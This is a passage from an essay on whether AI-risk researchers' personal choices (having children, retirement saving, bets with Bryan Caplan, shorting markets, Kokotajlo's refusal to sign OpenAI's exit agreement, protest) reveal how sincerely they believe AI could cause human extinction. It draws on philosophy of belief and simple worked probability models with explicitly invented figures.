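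The reason Hao gives for their choice is also ambiguous. The interviewer asked about polar bears, flowers and clean water, which suggests environmental collapse. Hao then moved straight on to people in "more extreme parts of the community" who would like all humans to make way for a superior intelligence. Someone who welcomes that is in a very different position from Krueger, who dreads it, even if neither has children. Later in the interview, Hao said the bosses are "the ones that are going to be fine" because they can afford bunkers. This is her own view of who will escape the damage, so it doesn't contradict what she said about their beliefs, but it makes it harder to tell which disaster she thinks they expect.

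Another reporter could therefore follow up Hao's remark, but it is too vague to show that childlessness is common among AI executives, let alone that fear of AI is the usual cause.

### Why a simple count would mislead

Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing the families of AI researchers by their p(doom), so no statistics support either the critics' claim that believers have children as usual or Hao's claim that many don't. The cases above can't show how common either choice is, because people who post about having children despite AI, or who write essays about deciding not to, are unlikely to be typical.

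Even if a survey found that people with a high p(doom) had fewer children than their colleagues, the cause might be something else, most obviously age. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 5% of AI researchers under 30 and 70% of those over 40 have children, whatever they think about extinction. If 80 out of 100 worried researchers are under 30 and the other 20 are over 40, 18 of the 100 are parents. If 20 out of 100 unworried researchers are under 30 and the other 80 are over 40, 57 are parents. Fear of AI would seem to have cut parenthood by about two-thirds, even though it had no effect.

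Age could also mislead in the other direction. Samuel Marks says that senior employees at Anthropic are generally more concerned. If he is right, and they are also older, the most worried people there may have the most children, and a critic could wrongly conclude that worry doesn't affect the decision to have them.

Income, city and profession cause similar problems. The commenter who would consider starting a family if they had a million dollars might already have done so as a well-paid engineer. An academic on short contracts may wait for a permanent job before having children, and someone at a company in San Francisco may wait until they can afford a second bedroom. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would have to compare people of the same age, income, city and profession who differ in how likely they think extinction is.

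The people most worried about AI may also have been less inclined to want children in the first place. In November 2010, users of LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, were already debating whether to stay "child-free", according to *Should you have children*, a list of discussions on the site. Their reasons for not having children included the time children take, a preference for autonomy, and not feeling prepared. A community that attracts people who feel this way will have fewer children than average even if none of its members fears AI.

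Comparing AI researchers now with those of ten years ago wouldn't work either, because people everywhere are having fewer children. Luisa Rodriguez and Rob Wiblin, who host a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, say global fertility has fallen 4.5 times as fast since 2016 as in the decade before. Worry about AI has grown over the same years, so a drop in births among researchers may only reflect the general decline.

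Some people may also become more worried about AI once they have a child to lose. If a survey found that parents had a higher p(doom) than their childless colleagues, it might only mean that parenthood had raised it. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask parents what they expected from AI when they decided to have each child. Many would have trouble remembering, and some would never have thought about AI at the time.

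## What having children reveals about belief

An exact count of parents worried about AI risk wouldn't settle what they believe. The usual reply, that many risk researchers are parents, only restates step 2 of the critic's argument. The two sides draw different conclusions from that fact because they combine it with different assumptions.

| | The critic | The person replying |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Nobody who sincerely expected extinction would have children | These researchers sincerely expect extinction |
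| Observes | These researchers have children | These researchers have children |
| Concludes | These researchers don't sincerely expect extinction | Some people who sincerely expect extinction have children |

Both arguments are valid, but each side assumes what the other denies, so someone undecided will learn nothing from the exchange.

The reply works only if there is separate reason to think that at least one of the parents is sincere. One is enough, because step 1 is about every sincere believer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee who claimed to be among the gloomiest forecasters and was having a child anyway would refute step 1, if the employee meant what they said. A critic can claim instead that *hardly any* sincere believers would have children, which is more plausible and allows for a few exceptions. But then the critic can conclude in step 3 only that a parent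 who gives the warning is probably insincere, and has to say how likely that is.

### Why the choice doesn't isolate a belief

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a practice called revealed preference. If a shopper keeps buying pears when apples cost the same, she probably prefers pears. The inference works because she knows what both fruits are, so only her tastes are left to explain the choice. A critic who concludes that parents don't believe in AI risk because they had a child is inferring beliefs, not desires. To do that, the critic would have to know how much the parents wanted a child, and outsiders rarely know this.

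A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a couple could score a child who grows up as worth G to them, a child who dies young as worth S, and the burdens of having a child as C. If p is the chance they give to the child dying young, and they go by the average outcome, they have the child when:

(1 − p) × G + p × S > C

As long as G is larger than S, that is the same as p < (G − C) ÷ (G − S).

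In an example with invented scores, a hesitant couple mainly look forward to having an adult child and dread the early years, so G is 10, S is 0 and C is 8. They will have a baby only if they put the risk below 20%, so an observer who knows their scores can conclude from a birth that their estimate is below 20%. An eager couple love small children and don't mind the work, so G is 10, S is 4 and C is 3, and the formula gives a limit of about 117%. Since no risk can be that high, they would have the baby even if they were certain it would die young, and an observer learns nothing about their estimate from the birth. An observer who doesn't know the scores can't tell which couple is hesitant and which is eager.

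The eager couple is less far-fetched than it may sound, because the new parent who thought a single month with a baby would have been worth it held a similar view.

A choice is better evidence of what someone believes when the same person faces it twice with different beliefs. Kokotajlo shortened his timelines after having one child and said that this was why he didn't have a second. If he wanted the second about as much as he had wanted the first, the change in his forecast is the most likely explanation. But many people want a first child much more than a second, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of his forecast.

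### How much a child should change a listener's mind

A birth can still be some evidence about belief. How much depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would have children if sincere divided by the probability if insincere. Nobody has measured either probability, so all the figures here are invented.

Suppose a listener is 70% confident that a speaker is sincere about extinction, and then learns that the speaker is a parent. The listener thinks 60% of sincere people like the speaker would have children, compared with 75% of insincere people. Out of 1,000 such speakers, 700 are sincere, of whom 420 are parents, and 300 are insincere, of whom 225 are parents. So 420 of the 645 parents are sincere, and the listener's confidence should fall from 70% to about 65%.

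If the listener thinks that only 5% of sincere people would have children, 35 of the 700 sincere people are parents. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 15, and 35 of the 260 parents are sincere, so the listener's confidence should fall to about 13%.

| Share of sincere people who would have children | Confidence if the speaker is a parent | Confidence if the speaker is childless |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 79% |
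| 32% | 50% | 86% |
| 5% | 13% | 90% |

The listener learned the same fact in each case, so the difference between 65% and 13% comes entirely from step 1. A critic who says "but they have children!" is relying almost entirely on a strong view about what sincere people do.

The news would bring this listener down to even odds only if sincere belief cut the share of people who have children by more than half, from 75% to about 32%. The nearest evidence, from the survey of climate scientists, suggests a much smaller effect. Extinction is a worse prospect than warming, so believing in it could well have a larger effect, though this should also depend on the forecast. If the forecast is that everyone will almost certainly die within five years, perhaps 5% of sincere believers would have children. Among people who put the risk at 10% this century, the sincere and the insincere would probably have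 children at nearly the same rate, so learning that one of them is a parent should barely change anyone's mind about their sincerity.

The column for childless speakers is a problem for critics, because if parenthood is strong evidence that a speaker is insincere, childlessness must be evidence of sincerity. A critic who accepts the 5% figure should therefore think David Krueger, who has no children, is more likely to mean what he says. A critic who dismisses parents as frauds and childless speakers as cranks isn't using conduct as a test.

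Listeners also start with different levels of confidence. Someone who started at 20% would drop to about 17% on the milder assumption. That listener and the one who started at 70% would still disagree about as much as they did before hearing about the children, so they would do better to discuss why their starting estimates were so far apart.

### Evidence that doesn't involve children

Some people held these views long before there was much money in them. Anna Salamon was recruiting for AI safety in about 2008, when there was no chatbot to advertise or share sale to promote. This is good evidence that she didn't take up the idea as marketing, but weaker evidence of what anyone believes now. A person who has given fifteen years to a cause has friends and a reputation that depend on it, and may find it hard to notice their own doubts.

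Career changes are more recent evidence. Sharon Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and Kokotajlo was a former employee with a grievance. The departures listed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* can be hard to interpret. Cullen O'Keefe left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI, perhaps out of conviction or perhaps just because it was a good job. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced his resignation in February 2024 without giving a reason, and answered "no comment" when asked for one.

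Saunders may simply have been discreet, but OpenAI's exit papers gave people in his position a powerful reason to say nothing.

### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper had seen those papers, and Simon Willison quoted her description on his blog. The papers barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, in effect shares they already owned, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars. The forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* quotes further terms, which gave people sixty days to sign and let OpenAI exclude former employees from the annual events where they sold their shares. Even those who signed therefore had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

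Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He had quit by 18 April 2024, and *OpenAI Exodus* quotes him as saying he left because he had lost confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause.

He explained what this had cost him in a forum thread started by simeon_c, a user who thought donors should reward him for it. The equity was hard to value, he said, but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When a reader asked what he meant, he clarified that the family still had the other 15%, and he told readers not to worry about them. TIME estimates that the equity was worth about $2 million, so if both estimates are right, the family kept roughly $350,000.

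His reason was that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. He didn't yet know what he would say or whether the sacrifice had been worth it, and he was a bit scared of media attention. The confidentiality promises he had made on joining also still limited what he could say.

Others in the thread discussed whether he had chosen well. One asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another thought that anyone who signed such an agreement with a leading AI company should be ruled out of senior jobs in AI safety, and that Kokotajlo had a decent chance of getting one, so he was probably right to refuse. A third suggested paying for a lawsuit instead, since a court might well stop OpenAI from taking back equity that people had already earned.

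After the terms became public in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so, whether or not people signed. He invited former employees who had signed the old papers to contact him and have them fixed. Someone in the thread pointed out to Kokotajlo that this invitation didn't mention people who had refused to sign. Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end, but when he refused, he expected to lose most of what his family owned, and his sincerity should be judged by that expectation.

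He later joined other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a public letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The letter asked for protection for staff who warn the public.

### Costly signals

Kokotajlo's refusal is an example of a *costly signal*, an act that supports a claim because someone who didn't believe the claim would lose a lot by doing it. When people gain something by being believed, the act separates believers from pretenders only if believers lose less than that gain and pretenders lose more, so a large loss isn't enough by itself. For example, a company whose fridges last can offer a ten-year guarantee at little cost, but the same guarantee would ruin a company whose fridges don't last.

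The refusal fits this pattern fairly well. A man who expects AI to overturn or end ordinary life within a few years has less reason than his neighbours to value a retirement fund, and more reason to want the freedom to call his old employer reckless. If he thought the danger was invented, he would be giving up $2 million for the right to criticise the company over something he didn't believe. The fit isn't perfect, because a believer could also have taken the money and spent it on reducing the risk.

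Refusing also benefited Kokotajlo by making him well known and strengthening his standing for policy work, and a cynical and ambitious enough person might have foreseen this. But $2 million is a lot to pay for the chance of a good reputation, and he seems to have had no plan for using it.

A bigger limitation is that the refusal supports his belief about OpenAI more directly than his belief about extinction. He had said he didn't trust the company to act responsibly, and people don't usually give up most of their wealth to keep the right to criticise a company they trust. But someone who thought extinction very unlikely could do the same because they hated gagging clauses.

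Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of people who sincerely feared extinction would have refused in his place, compared with 2% of people who didn't. The likelihood ratio is 15, so a listener who was 70% confident that he is sincere should now be about 97% confident. Kokotajlo is also a father. If the listener accepts the critic's harshest figure, that only 5% of sincere people would have children, the likelihood ratio for fatherhood is one in fifteen. The two ratios cancel out, so the listener's confidence should fall no lower than 70%. This calculation treats the two acts as independent evidence and assumes that he was already this worried when he had the child, which he may not have been.

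Staying childless can also be evidence that someone sincerely worries about AI, but only if they wanted children, since otherwise they give up nothing. Salamon did want a child, and it is very hard to see why she would have held back if she were only pretending to worry.

### Why people look at what speakers do

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people have good reason to watch what others do before adopting their beliefs, because speakers can easily lie. Learners therefore give extra weight to what Henrich calls *credibility-enhancing displays*, acts that a person would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief. For example, a forager who says that a strange mushroom is good to eat is much more convincing after eating one.

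Displays of this kind needn't require the believer to sacrifice anything. The forager who really thinks the mushroom is safe gets a meal and gives up nothing by eating it. The theory of costly signals mostly explains how people show others what they are like, for instance that they are loyal to a group, whereas Henrich wanted to explain how beliefs spread, including religious beliefs whose followers make painful sacrifices.

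On this account, critics who bring up children are reacting as people ordinarily do when someone says the water is poisoned and then drinks it. Coxon's resignation was the sort of display that audiences look for, and it drew far more attention than years of technical papers had. A researcher who says that AI may kill everyone and then goes back to work, or home to a new baby, seems to show that they don't believe it.

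Having a child is an ambiguous display of belief. People don't eat mushrooms they think are deadly, whatever else they want, but they have many reasons for wanting a child that are strong enough to outweigh a large risk. Any display also shows at most what the person believes. A forager may eat a poisonous mushroom because he sincerely thinks it is safe, and then everyone who copies him gets ill.

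People can nevertheless stop believing something because of how its advocates behave. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) cites research by Sauvayre on how people leave cults. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values set off the final stage of doubt, for example when a member concluded that the guru had behaved immorally, and evidence against the doctrine mattered less. A similar effect may explain why charges of hypocrisy are so popular in arguments about AI.

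### Believing something without living by it

The discussion so far has treated sincerity as all or nothing, which works for the arithmetic but doesn't always describe people accurately. A more careful critic can grant that worried parents aren't lying and argue that they don't *fully* believe what they say.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) describes people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as though their own were superior. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't, and calls them "in-between" cases. A researcher who argues at a workshop that humanity will probably die out, then goes home and doesn't think about it again, might also be an in-between case.

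His essay *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends the demanding idea of belief behind this. Someone who sincerely judges something to be true but doesn't act and react accordingly, he argues, doesn't really or fully believe it. He rejects the view, which he calls intellectualist, that sincere judgement may be enough for belief. He recommends his own view partly because it directs attention to how people generally live, which he thinks matters most about them, and encourages them to examine themselves.

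This supports the milder version of the children argument. But if belief depends on how someone generally lives, a critic can't choose one act and ignore the rest. A woman who has a baby, gives up a well-paid job over AI safety and lies awake worrying about superintelligence has a life that mostly fits the belief, even if having the baby doesn't. An in-between believer is also no more reassuring to outsiders than the bridge engineers who haven't taken their own calculations to heart.

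Van Leeuwen's theory helps the critic more. He thinks that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes, much as "jade" covers two minerals. *Factual belief* is the attitude most people have to the claim that dogs have noses. It guides what they do in every setting, contrary evidence tends to destroy it whether they like it or not, and they rely on it when they think about other things. For example, people who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat imagine it sinking, because they factually believe that it is marble and that marble sinks.

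*Religious credence* generally lacks these features. It guides action mainly in religious settings, people elaborate on it freely, and it is vulnerable to the authority of special people, such as a guru whose disgrace ends the belief. Van Leeuwen quotes research by Astuti and Harris on the Vezo of Madagascar, who believe in the power of their ancestors when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but at other times think of death as total annihilation.

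If fear of AI were like this, worried parents would have two pictures of the future. They would use one, in which everyone dies, at conferences and on forums, where it marks them as members of the group. They would use the other, in which their daughter goes to university, whenever they made a real decision. The critic could then say that the second picture was what they factually believed. This is the best version of the argument from conduct, because it gives the critic the low private estimate needed to reassure everyone else without accusing anybody of fraud.

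Some of the evidence fits this view. The rationalist community admires certain people, and its members may change their forecasts partly because those people change theirs. Its writers also like to write detailed scenarios, though forecasters do the same for ordinary purposes.

Much of the evidence doesn't fit the view that belief in AI risk is a religious credence. Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano have both revised their forecasts, whereas religious credences generally don't change in response to evidence. What Julia Wise and her friends expect from AI also affects how they bring up their children, so the belief guides their behavior far from any conference, just as the belief that the statue is marble guides behavior outside worship.

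Schwitzgebel reviewed Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and one of his objections also applies to AI. The book describes a member of the Vineyard, a Christian movement, who said that a shock from a coffeemaker was a demonic attack but also repaired the coffeemaker. Van Leeuwen takes the repair as a sign that the person doesn't factually believe in the demon. Schwitzgebel answers that it shows only that the person isn't 100% sure. Someone about 75% confident in the demon would still be sensible to fix the wiring. Most people who warn about AI claim much less than 75% confidence in extinction, so we should expect them to prepare for a normal future, including one with children.

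His other objection is that people who hold two different attitudes shouldn't feel any conflict between them. Nobody is troubled by imagining that the Earth is young while knowing that it is billions of years old. He suspects that most religious people do feel pressure to reconcile their doctrines with the facts, which would suggest that they have one picture of the world, not two. He calls this a conjecture that researchers could test. The parents and would-be parents who write about AI feel that pressure too, and Jurkovic wrote an essay about it.

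Schwitzgebel also notes that the book gives no systematic evidence of how many religious people are make-believers. No such evidence exists for AI researchers.

### How common it is

It may be normal for beliefs to guide behaviour in some settings and not others, in which case this pattern wouldn't distinguish fear of AI from other beliefs. Neil Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, surveys a wide range of data and argues that people's beliefs about secular facts also depend on context, while supernatural beliefs often do guide behaviour outside religious settings. He thinks both kinds of belief vary with how easily and intuitively an idea comes to mind. Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, rejects that explanation and keeps his distinction between religious and factual belief, so philosophers haven't settled the matter.

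Darrell Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends the idea that a person's confidence can itself change with the setting. His example is someone who sincerely says death isn't bad and then trembles when it is close. Similarly, a researcher's p(doom) might be 30% at a desk and 3% in a maternity ward, and both estimates could be sincere at the time.

According to *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (2025), earlier psychological theories don't explain when a particular belief will influence what someone does, though journalists and other lay observers often assume that beliefs are the main drivers of behaviour. The paper emphasises the inference from belief to action. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and never conclude that they shouldn't have children, either because the thought hasn't occurred to them or because they considered it and didn't think it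 followed.

A belief can be true even if the person who holds it doesn't act on it in daily life. Many people in San Francisco know that a major earthquake is likely but have never anchored their bookcases to the wall.

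## The same test applied to savings, bets, protest and manner

Critics also ask worried people about their money. The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom later asked him how this affected his own life, and whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement. The professor avoided the questions, which Bloom granted were none of his business. Bloom suspected the professor didn't want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived.

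Avoiding the questions proves little, because many people would rather not discuss their finances at a festival. But the questions were good ones. If the professor is right, an eight-year-old has about a 1% chance of living to eighteen, so a parent who shares his view and still pays into a college fund should be able to explain why. In one respect, savings are also a better test of belief than children. Hardly anyone wants a pension for its own sake, as people want a child, so what someone does about a pension depends less on desires that outsiders can't see.

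### Six researchers and their pensions

In November 2026 Business Insider published an article on how six AI safety researchers were preparing for retirement. Mint summarised it in English, and Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) gave a fuller account in Greek.

| Researcher | Estimate of the risk from AI | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in as much as he can |
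| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Plans much as he would anyway |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on it |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Hasn't contributed for about ten years |
| Adam Gleave, head of the research group FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% within a few years | Saves more than before |
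| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Hasn't changed his plans |

The stated risk doesn't predict who saves. The two researchers with the highest estimates save, the next two don't, and the last two do.

Some of this could be due to the different time spans, but adjusting for them makes the contrast between Yampolskiy and Soares even sharper. If Yampolskiy's risk is the same in every decade, 99.9% over a century works out at 50% per decade, which is almost exactly where Soares's estimate starts. Yampolskiy makes the largest contributions he can, and Soares makes none. (Yampolskiy may think the risk is higher in some decades than in others.)

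The two who don't save both think extinction is more likely than not and could come within ten years. That might be a pattern, but six people are too few to establish one, and Business Insider warned that they don't necessarily represent the field.

### Saving for the futures that need it

Yampolskiy says that even a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if that happens. A pension is only useful in futures where people survive, so a saver has to decide how much to give up now for those futures. Yampolskiy is fairly well off and avoids luxuries, so making the maximum contributions probably doesn't reduce his comfort much. It would be odd for someone struggling to pay the rent to do the same for a 0.1% chance.

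He also understates his own case. The 0.1% is the chance that humanity survives for a century, but he only needs it to last until he retires. At 50% per decade, someone who plans to retire in twenty years has a 25% chance of doing so.

The forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests that people estimate the chance that AI won't have transformed the world by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Someone who usually saves $10,000 a year and thinks the chance is 25% would save $2,500, or somewhat more by the writer's own rough calculations. The rule discounts futures in which AI makes everyone rich as well as those in which it kills everyone, so someone who follows it and saves almost nothing could be very optimistic about AI. Elon Musk has argued that AI could bring such abundance that ordinary retirement saving becomes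 less important.

Fear of AI can also lead people to save more. Gleave has increased his savings because he thinks superintelligent AI may eliminate many jobs and make his future income uncertain. About half of his portfolio is in global index funds, and he also holds large stakes in companies that supply computing power and memory chips for AI. If AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money on those shares but have many working years to earn it back.

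Others want to be able to reach their money quickly. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wasn't paying into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, because he wanted the money to be accessible in case of a disaster, such as a war involving AI. That is a plan for surviving a catastrophe, but by August 2025 he also expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired, according to Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, which cites an article in The Atlantic.

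Saving in some accounts is almost no evidence of what the saver believes about AI risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* wrote that Americans can take their money out of a Roth account, another kind of pension, whenever they like and pay no tax on the gains. The commenter thought it was better than an ordinary taxable savings account even for someone *certain* that the world will end by 2030.

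Soares has been more explicit about his reasons than most. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said in an interview published on 21 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*. He still has a 401(k) from his time at Google but hasn't paid into one since he left. Changing jobs would have ended his contributions to Google's plan anyway, so the better evidence of his views is that he didn't start again elsewhere. In 2025 he had told The Atlantic that he didn't expect the world to be around. He also says that extinction isn't inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it.

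People can also adjust their saving as their beliefs change, whereas parents can't reverse a birth. Soares could start paying in again next month. In the forum discussion *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, someone who had been unsure about saving came to regret every contribution after the release of two AI models, Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Their best guess about when powerful AI would arrive had barely changed, but they had mostly ruled out a much later arrival. Those later dates are the only ones that matter for a pension, because they leave time for an ordinary retirement.

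### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A pessimist who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan has the optimist pay first. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking the Earth's surface on that date.

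Suppose a pessimist puts the chance that AI ends the world before the deadline at p. The pessimist receives $100 for certain and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p). These amounts are equal when p is 50%, so if we ignore interest, the bet is attractive only to someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is more likely than not. Interest lowers the threshold to about 35% if savings earn 2% a year above inflation, because a debt of $200 due in thirteen years is then equivalent to about $155 today.

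Nobody else accepted the same terms for nine years, until Greg Colburn did, as Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, also adjusted for inflation, on the same date. Because less than four years remained, the bet makes financial sense for him only if he puts the risk at about 46% or more. Caplan thinks AI's rapid progress since 2017 should make these terms more appealing to pessimists than the original ones.

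Most worried people should turn this offer down even if they are sincere. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a whole decade. Someone who puts the risk at 50% over ten years, spread evenly, puts the chance of extinction in the first four years below 25%. So someone about as pessimistic as Soares would expect to lose money to Caplan, and turning him down isn't evidence of a secretly low p(doom).

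The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, the 2017 bet was just a loan. He asked whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ends. The bet's main weakness as a test is that any lender loses its money in an extinction, so a pessimist who wants cash now should look for the cheapest loan. Doubling a debt in four years amounts to interest of about 19% a year above inflation, and many people can borrow for less.

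Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair objection to someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030. But someone who puts the risk at 25% would expect a 75% chance of surviving with an enormous debt, perhaps with a family to support. Many people worried about AI also care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying themselves before it.

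Accepting the bet doesn't show much either. One of Caplan's readers complained that the sums were trivial compared with the participants' incomes. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the bet didn't necessarily mean he held a strong view. He had lost several thousand dollars betting in 2016, partly by backing the Go champion Lee Sedol against the program AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning. He was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to help humanity, since Caplan could win only if the world survived.

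A stranger bet in the same comments is more revealing. In 2008 a reader paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligence that doesn't share human aims and the world isn't destroyed. He owes nothing if nobody builds one, so the bet has no deadline. The stake is small, but the odds are 100 to 1. If he thought such an AI was bound to arrive, he would have to put humanity's chance of surviving it below about 1% to expect a profit, ignoring interest.

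Pessimists can also bet on something that people will be alive to see. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if the economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044, as both AI's critics and its enthusiasts predict. Karnofsky wins if, for example, world output, adjusted for inflation, quadruples. A pessimist could also bet that governments will halt the construction of large data centres, and would then collect in the futures where money is most useful. Such bets test forecasts about AI quite well, but someone could win all of them without expecting extinction.

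### Cowen's challenge to short the market

In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that pessimists bet that prices in some financial markets will fall or swing more wildly. He says they could collect their profits as things began to go wrong and spend them relieving suffering in Somalia until the end came.

The science writer Tom Chivers thought this missed the point. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone, so shorting would be a terrible idea in the likely case and pointless if everyone dies. The newsletter Slow Boring supports his view by describing the investment advice that people worried about AI safety give, most of which assumes that prices will rise. They recommended buying Nvidia, which paid off well, and some suggest options that pay out if the stock market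 climbs steeply. This is a sensible way to invest, given that they expect AI to become very powerful before it becomes lethal.

Cowen answered this in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), where he proposes spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and keeping the rest of one's portfolio invested in rising prices. A put is a right to sell at a set price, and the kind he means is cheap because it pays only after a severe crash. He thinks most disasters would have a frightening middle stage in which the owner could profit from the puts. He writes that people's shorts "reveal your true soul." Holding AI shares doesn't impress him, because they can earn normal returns even if the theory behind them is wrong.

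His proposal deals with Chivers's objection, but it is a poor investment for many sincere people. Suppose a researcher estimates a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade and thinks that half of such disasters would begin with a slump long enough to trade in. The researcher would have a 5% chance of collecting because of AI, after spending at least $50,000. To break even on AI alone, the put options would have to pay out $1 million, and the money would arrive shortly before it became useless.

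Cowen also argues that anyone who says the end will come without warning is predicting that the case for AI risk will never persuade more investors than it does now. That is a good challenge, but persuaded investors wouldn't necessarily sell their shares, because cash will be worth no more than shares if everyone dies.

Interest rates are a more likely place to look. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect extinction have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Explosive growth from safe AI would also raise rates, for a different reason. A believer unsure whether AI would bring disaster or abundance could therefore bet on higher rates, one of several trades discussed in Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk*. Chow and colleagues infer from low rates that investors in general rejected the idea of transformative AI within ten years, but the people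 giving the warnings already know that most investors disagree with them.

Cowen suspects that few if any worried people buy puts, and that this is because they sense deep down that it won't be so bad. He may be right about some of them. But most people have never bought a put, even against other things they fear, and many wouldn't know how.

### Why sincere believers don't attack data centres

One version of the test is the claim that people who really believed in the danger would be bombing data centres. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* gives reasons why AI researchers don't. Many think that humanity can't survive in the long run without superintelligent AI, so they want someone to build it safely. Many also think that the first superintelligence will stop all its rivals, which makes it vital that careful people build it first. Goedecke adds that nobody can bomb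 every data centre in the world.

The first two reasons apply to people who want to build AI, so they don't explain why someone like Soares, who wants to stop it altogether, is also peaceful. Morality explains most of that. Believing that a danger is enormous doesn't make it acceptable to hurt a security guard or an electrician, and most people who fear AI share that ordinary conviction. Even people who would allow violence to prevent a disaster usually require the disaster to be close and nearly certain, and the violence to be likely to prevent it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that an attack would be unnecessary.

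The attack would also almost certainly fail. Companies would rebuild and hire more guards, the knowledge of how to train AI would survive, and development would continue in other countries. Politicians who now agree to meet campaigners would stop, and the public would associate fear of AI with terrorism, which would make extinction harder to prevent. Millions of people marched against nuclear weapons in the 1980s without trying to blow any up, and few people concluded from this that they weren't really afraid.

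People can also show they believe in the risk by giving up time or money. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic that a community organiser held in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping people from the two companies might meet and work out a deal. One guest, Elliot Callender, had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI and planned to spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Another, Matthew Khoriaty, had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the salary.

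Callender also said that he now steps onto crossings while cars are still coming. He reckons that saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of being hit, but that it wouldn't be if he had much more time left. His sums hold up. If every hit is fatal, the trade breaks even for someone with about 32 years to live, so it makes sense for a young man with an otherwise normal life expectancy only if he expects the world to end soon. The real danger is surely higher than his figure, which makes the habit unsafe to copy. But his belief about AI affects how he crosses the road, which is hard to explain if he holds it only for show.

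### Why calm talk of extinction sounds insincere

Many people doubt the warnings because of how the speakers sound. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, assumes that safety researchers mean what they say and asks why they have so much trouble convincing anyone. He thinks Hubinger announced the possible end of humanity as if it were a fun fact, like many of his colleagues enjoying *Magic: the Gathering*. Hubinger's post, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), invites that reading because it follows a cheerful exclamation mark with an admission that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

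Wennerberg found the opposite fault in the other example, where dry qualifications buried the threat. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had written that there was maybe a 20% chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, wondered what went on in the mind of someone who could think the apocalypse was imminent and respond with a long, carefully worded post.

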